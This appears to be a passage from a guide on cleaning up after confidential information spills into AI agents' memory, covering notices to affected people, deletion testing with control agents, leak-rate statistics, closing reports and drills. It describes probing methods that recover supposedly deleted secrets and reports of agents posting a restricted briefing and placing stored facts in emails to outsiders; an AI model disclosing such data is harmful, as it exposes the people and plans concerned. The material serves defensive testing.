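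The Afghan case shows how notices to individuals can fall short. According to AfghanEvac, the British government estimated that its notice reached 96% of those affected. But the notice didn't tell them which of their details the file contained, whether it covered their relatives or what they should do. The staffed phone line operated only in English, and its operators couldn't tell callers whether they were affected. In a survey of 231 people who had received the news, 38% found the security advice helpful. According to a passage of the committee's report quoted by the claimants' law firm, Leigh Day, the government should have treated notification as a response to "safeguarding need, not simply as public messaging".

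The company's letter to an employee named in the memo should include what the memo contained about them, who may have seen it and when, and what the company has done since. It should also include the name of a person they can call who has permission to discuss their case. The company can draft most of the letter before any spill happens and fill in the facts afterwards.

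## Testing the clean-up and closing the incident

Before the company gives the sales agents their rebuilt memory back, it has to find out whether they can still reveal the acquisition plan. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) recommends checking restored systems and fixing the cause of the incident before the systems return to normal use.

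The engineer has a receipt from the memory software, but it confirms only that one record has been deleted from one store. The engineer could also ask an agent about the acquisition and get the answer "I have no information about that", but this would test only one question.

### Comparing an agent with one that never saw the secret

*AfterDeleteBench* tests deletion with pairs of agents. The researchers gave one agent an invented secret code, let the memory software copy it into a summary, and then deleted the original message. The other agent went through the same steps with a harmless message. Both agents had the same model and background facts and got the same questions. If only the first agent can give the code, it must have kept something from before the deletion, because the second was just as likely to guess it.

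With the model Qwen2.5-7B, one direct question recovered the code from 68% of 200 agents in one set and 64% in another. None of the controls produced it.

These averages combine two very different results. The question recovered about 91% of the codes in the first set when at least one record had stated the whole code. It recovered none when separate records held different parts of the code, and seven other ways of questioning the agents also failed. A company that tested only codes split across records would have concluded that deletion worked.

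In a later experiment, the researchers labelled every stored part and made the rule for joining the parts public. The complete code appeared nowhere in memory, but three models reconstructed it in 62% to 99% of cases. When the researchers left out one part, no model could give the full code, though most replies still contained the region, which was part of it. In the sales spill, the region alone would reveal part of the plan, so a test has to count partial answers too.

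Testers could not recover the code from any agent after the researchers removed or rebuilt every summary linked to the deleted message. To find those summaries, the researchers used a complete record of sources, which a company may not have. They also tried a filter that stopped agents from saving the exact code again. The filter blocked every attempt but erased nothing, and testers could still recover the code from 73.5% of agents in the first set, the same share as without the filter.

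A badly designed test can also miss a visible disclosure. The researchers' original instructions told models to put the answer in one field of a structured reply, but the scoring program checked another. Mistral and Phi-3 both scored zero on one set of 104 cases, although the code appeared in 77 of Mistral's replies and 78 of Phi-3's. A company should therefore keep the full replies and search all the text.

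The benchmark is limited because its three models were small, its secrets were invented codes, and its main summaries copied messages word for word. Scoring required an exact match, so the results provide little evidence about secrets that an agent can paraphrase, such as advice to avoid long contracts.

### Deletion in commercial products

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested five commercial products: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. They told each one facts about invented people, deleted the chats and saved memories, and waited 48 hours. All five still disclosed some of the information. Average disclosure ranged from 2.1% of answers for Claude to 17.8% for ChatGPT.

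After ordinary conversations and a full deletion, Gemini's replies to direct questions disclosed nothing, but 2.9% of its replies to indirect or pressuring questions disclosed facts. The products' own memory pages were also incomplete. Before the full deletion, direct questions about particular facts revealed about 21 percentage points more of the 83 facts than those pages listed.

Jarin and colleagues used free accounts and only two invented people, so the exact rates may not hold for a company's paid service. Their results are still a good reason not to accept an empty memory page as proof that the clean-up worked.

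### A test plan for the sales agents

1. **Prepare three agents.** The first is the cleaned agent. The second is a control with the same model, tools and customer records, whose memory never held anything from the spill. The third holds a harmless invented secret that nobody has deleted. If the questions can't get that secret out of the third agent, they are too weak to show that the first is clean. *AfterDeleteBench* had no agent of this kind, which its limitations section acknowledges.
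2. **Test the whole agent.** It should have the tools, search index and narrower account it will use at work. One test should have it try to open the memo, and the file server should refuse.
3. **Vary the questions.** Some should ask for a fact directly. Others should ask the agent to draft a renewal email, finish a sentence, or list everything it knows about a region. As Yao and colleagues found, an agent that passes one question may fail another, or act on deleted material without mentioning it.
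4. **Start a fresh session for each question, with saving to memory switched off.** Otherwise the test may put the secret back. In one *AfterDeleteBench* comparison using Qwen, 64 of 76 agents that had revealed the code gave it again in a new session. When they could save it first, all 76 did.
5. **Check messages and tool calls as well as replies.** With its memory switched on, Gemini put stored facts into emails to outsiders in 31.9% of the tests by Jarin and colleagues.
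6. **Compare behaviour with the control.** Both agents should recommend contract lengths and prices for the same kinds of customer.
7. **Ask ordinary sales questions.** An agent that has stopped working properly can look as if it has forgotten the secret.
8. **Repeat the test after the next overnight jobs, and again after a few days.** An old index or backup may have restored a copy.

Lin and colleagues tested models trained to forget facts about invented authors, and their results support steps 2 and 7. The researchers scored answers by how many words matched the correct answer. With Qwen3-8B, the method that seemed to make the model forget most when it was tested alone scored 16.8%. In a complete agent with memory and search, the same method scored 36.9%, the highest of the three methods. Another method scored only 4.1% when the model had a search tool, but 58% of the answers were empty,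 and it scored almost as low on facts the model was supposed to keep.

Behaviour is harder to test than words because even an agent that has never seen the memo will sometimes recommend a short contract, so the right result isn't zero. Suppose the control does so for 12 of 100 test customers and the cleaned agent for 14 of another 100. The difference is two percentage points, with a margin of error of about nine, so the memo could still be raising the rate by as much as 11 points. Testing 400 customers with each agent would halve the margin.

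The control also helps with secrets that people could guess, such as which of three plausible companies is the target. The organisation should worry if the cleaned agent names the right company much more often than the control does.

### What 300 clean answers prove

If an agent leaks in a share p of trials, the chance of seeing no leaks in n independent trials is:

(1 − p)^n

With a leak rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A company that sees 300 clean trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For n clean trials, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

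| Trials without a leak | Upper limit on the leak rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row shows how weak one clean answer is. (*AfterDeleteBench* gives a limit of 7.1% for 50 trials because it uses a two-sided interval, which is slightly more cautious.)

The limit applies only to the mix of questions in the test, so it doesn't cover questions that nobody asked. If the 300 trials consist of 30 questions asked ten times each, a question whose answers leak data a quarter of the time still has about a 6% chance of producing ten clean answers.

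The trials also have to be independent. Asking 300 questions in one session doesn't give 300 independent trials, because each answer can affect the next. Nor does asking the same question 300 times if the model always chooses the most likely next word, since it will normally give the same answer each time.

Most products choose words partly at random, so the test should use the same setting. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) studied models trained to forget information. Many looked clean when they always chose the most likely word, but leaked when the researchers sampled several answers. In one example, three models had been trained to forget a news story about a bus route's new number, 669, but each gave the number in at least one of 64 answers. A model retrained without the story also gave it, perhaps because the question included the old number, 666. Without that comparison,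 a tester might have mistaken a guess for a leak.

The owner also needs to know what a 1% leak rate would mean in practice. If the sales staff ask 200 questions of the tested kinds each month, the agents could leak part of the plan about twice a month. Even after 300 clean trials, that risk may be too high for something as sensitive as the target's name.

### Keeping the secret from the testers

A tester who asks "are we buying company A?" has to know the secret, and the question spreads it further. *AfterDeleteBench* avoids this by giving the secret only to the scoring program, not to the software that asks the questions.

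The company can divide the work in a similar way. One of the nine writes a restricted list of the exposed facts, including likely paraphrases and partial answers. A tester outside the nine writes questions about general topics, such as contracts, regional plans and prices. The replies go straight to restricted storage, so the tester doesn't learn the secret if the agent reveals it.

A program can search the replies for exact names and figures, but one of the nine should read them all to catch paraphrases. At 30 seconds each, 300 replies take two and a half hours. Using another model to score them would be quicker, but that model would need the list of secrets, so the owner would have to approve its access.

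Some tests need follow-up questions based on the agent's last answer, and someone already allowed to read the memo should ask them. If a question has to name the target, the tester can include it among ten similar questions about different companies and put them to an isolated copy of the agent, running on a model that the owner has approved for the memo. The company then deletes that copy of the agent and moves the test logs to restricted storage.

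### The closing report

NIST recommends using set criteria to decide when to declare recovery over. For the sales spill, the company could require a result for every known copy, a fix to the over-broad account, a passed test and completed notices. The security officer should write these criteria down before seeing the test results, or there will be pressure to accept whatever the agent scored.

Under Instruction 1001 from the Committee on National Security Systems, the final report is due once investigators know the information's exact locations. Applying that rule strictly could keep an agent spill open forever, because nobody can list every place where 22 readers might have repeated the briefing. A company can close the incident with some unknowns, provided it lists them in the report.

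The report should contain:

- **The spill:** when it happened, the memo's file identifier and version, and the route the information took.
- **The copies:** every place it reached, what the company did there, and whether the result is "checked", "confirmed by the provider" or "unknown".
- **The readers:** who could have seen the information, who did, and the evidence for that conclusion.
- **The test:** the software versions, types of question, number of trials, controls and every failure, including any that the engineer later fixed.
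- **The cause:** why the agent could open the memo, what has changed, and whether other agents have the same fault.
- **The harm and notices:** the latest damage assessment, whom the company told, and when.
- **The remaining risk:** what could still go wrong, who accepted it, until when, and what would reopen the case.

The US rules for defence contractors, in eCFR's *§ 117.8 Reporting requirements*, help with the third item. A final report must give "specific reasons" for concluding that a compromise did or did not occur, so "no evidence of disclosure" wouldn't be enough. The rules also require the name of the person primarily responsible and a record of that person's earlier incidents. If an agent caused the spill, the company should report the agent's identity and software version, who approved its access, and any earlier spills involving the same set-up.

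The incident report can become another spill. NIST advises restricting incident records to authorised staff. The company can put the memo's content and the agent's replies in a restricted annex, and refer to them only by identifiers in the version that engineers and managers read.

The acquisition's owner should accept the remaining risk to the plan, because the owner can judge how much harm a leak would do. The executive responsible for the sales agents should accept the risk of running them again. The engineer who did the clean-up shouldn't accept either risk, and the security officer should advise but not decide. If the owner and the executive disagree, the agents can continue with an empty memory until someone senior to both settles it.

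Accepting a risk doesn't remove any legal duty to notify employees or a regulator. The acceptance should have an end date. For the provider's copies, that could be the end of the retention period, when the security officer checks that no legal hold has extended it.

### Practising with a harmless marker

In a real spill, nobody knows how many copies the team missed. A drill can measure this, because the person running it knows where the copies are.

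The drill needs a marker, an invented fact that nobody could know or guess. Jarin and colleagues used rare but plausible values and made sure the invented card and social security numbers couldn't belong to real people. An invented acquisition would be a poor choice, because an employee might trade shares on it. A memo about renaming a warehouse "Quillbeck" would be safer. The memo could include a budget of $41,730, which an agent might round or reword. It could also include an instruction to stop offering Thursday deliveries to certain test customers, which could affect what the agent does.

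The drill leader lets a sales agent read the memo and gives it a task that leads it to save a summary and post to a channel of volunteers. The leader then adds a few copies by hand, such as one in a support ticket. The drill should use the company's normal systems, since a test system may lack an overnight job that everyone has forgotten. The legal department should know about the drill beforehand, but the responders shouldn't know the date. NIST also suggests including suppliers in exercises, so the team can find out how long the model provider takes to answer a deletion request.

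If the leader knows of 15 copies and the team finds 12, the three missing ones show where the records or search methods need work. The leader should also measure how long each stage takes. These are the times from the sales spill:

| Interval | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the agent reading the memo to somebody reporting it | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| From the report to suspending the connected sessions | 10 minutes |
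| From the report to hiding the briefing | 20 minutes |
| From the report to revoking the account's credentials | 30 minutes |
| From the report to the owner confirming the spill | 1 hour 5 minutes |
| From the report to confirming containment inside the company | 18 hours 50 minutes |

The drill should also measure how long it takes to list all the copies, pass the test and close the case. In the sales spill, noticing the problem took far longer than suspending the sessions, so an earlier alert would have helped most. But the agent finished its session in seven minutes, so a person might not have responded to an alert before the agent posted the briefing. An automatic pause would have been more reliable.

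The company should repeat the drill after changing its memory software, model provider or backup system. Three months after each drill, the leader can search for "Quillbeck" again. Any copy that turns up is harmless, and its location shows which system the clean-up missed.
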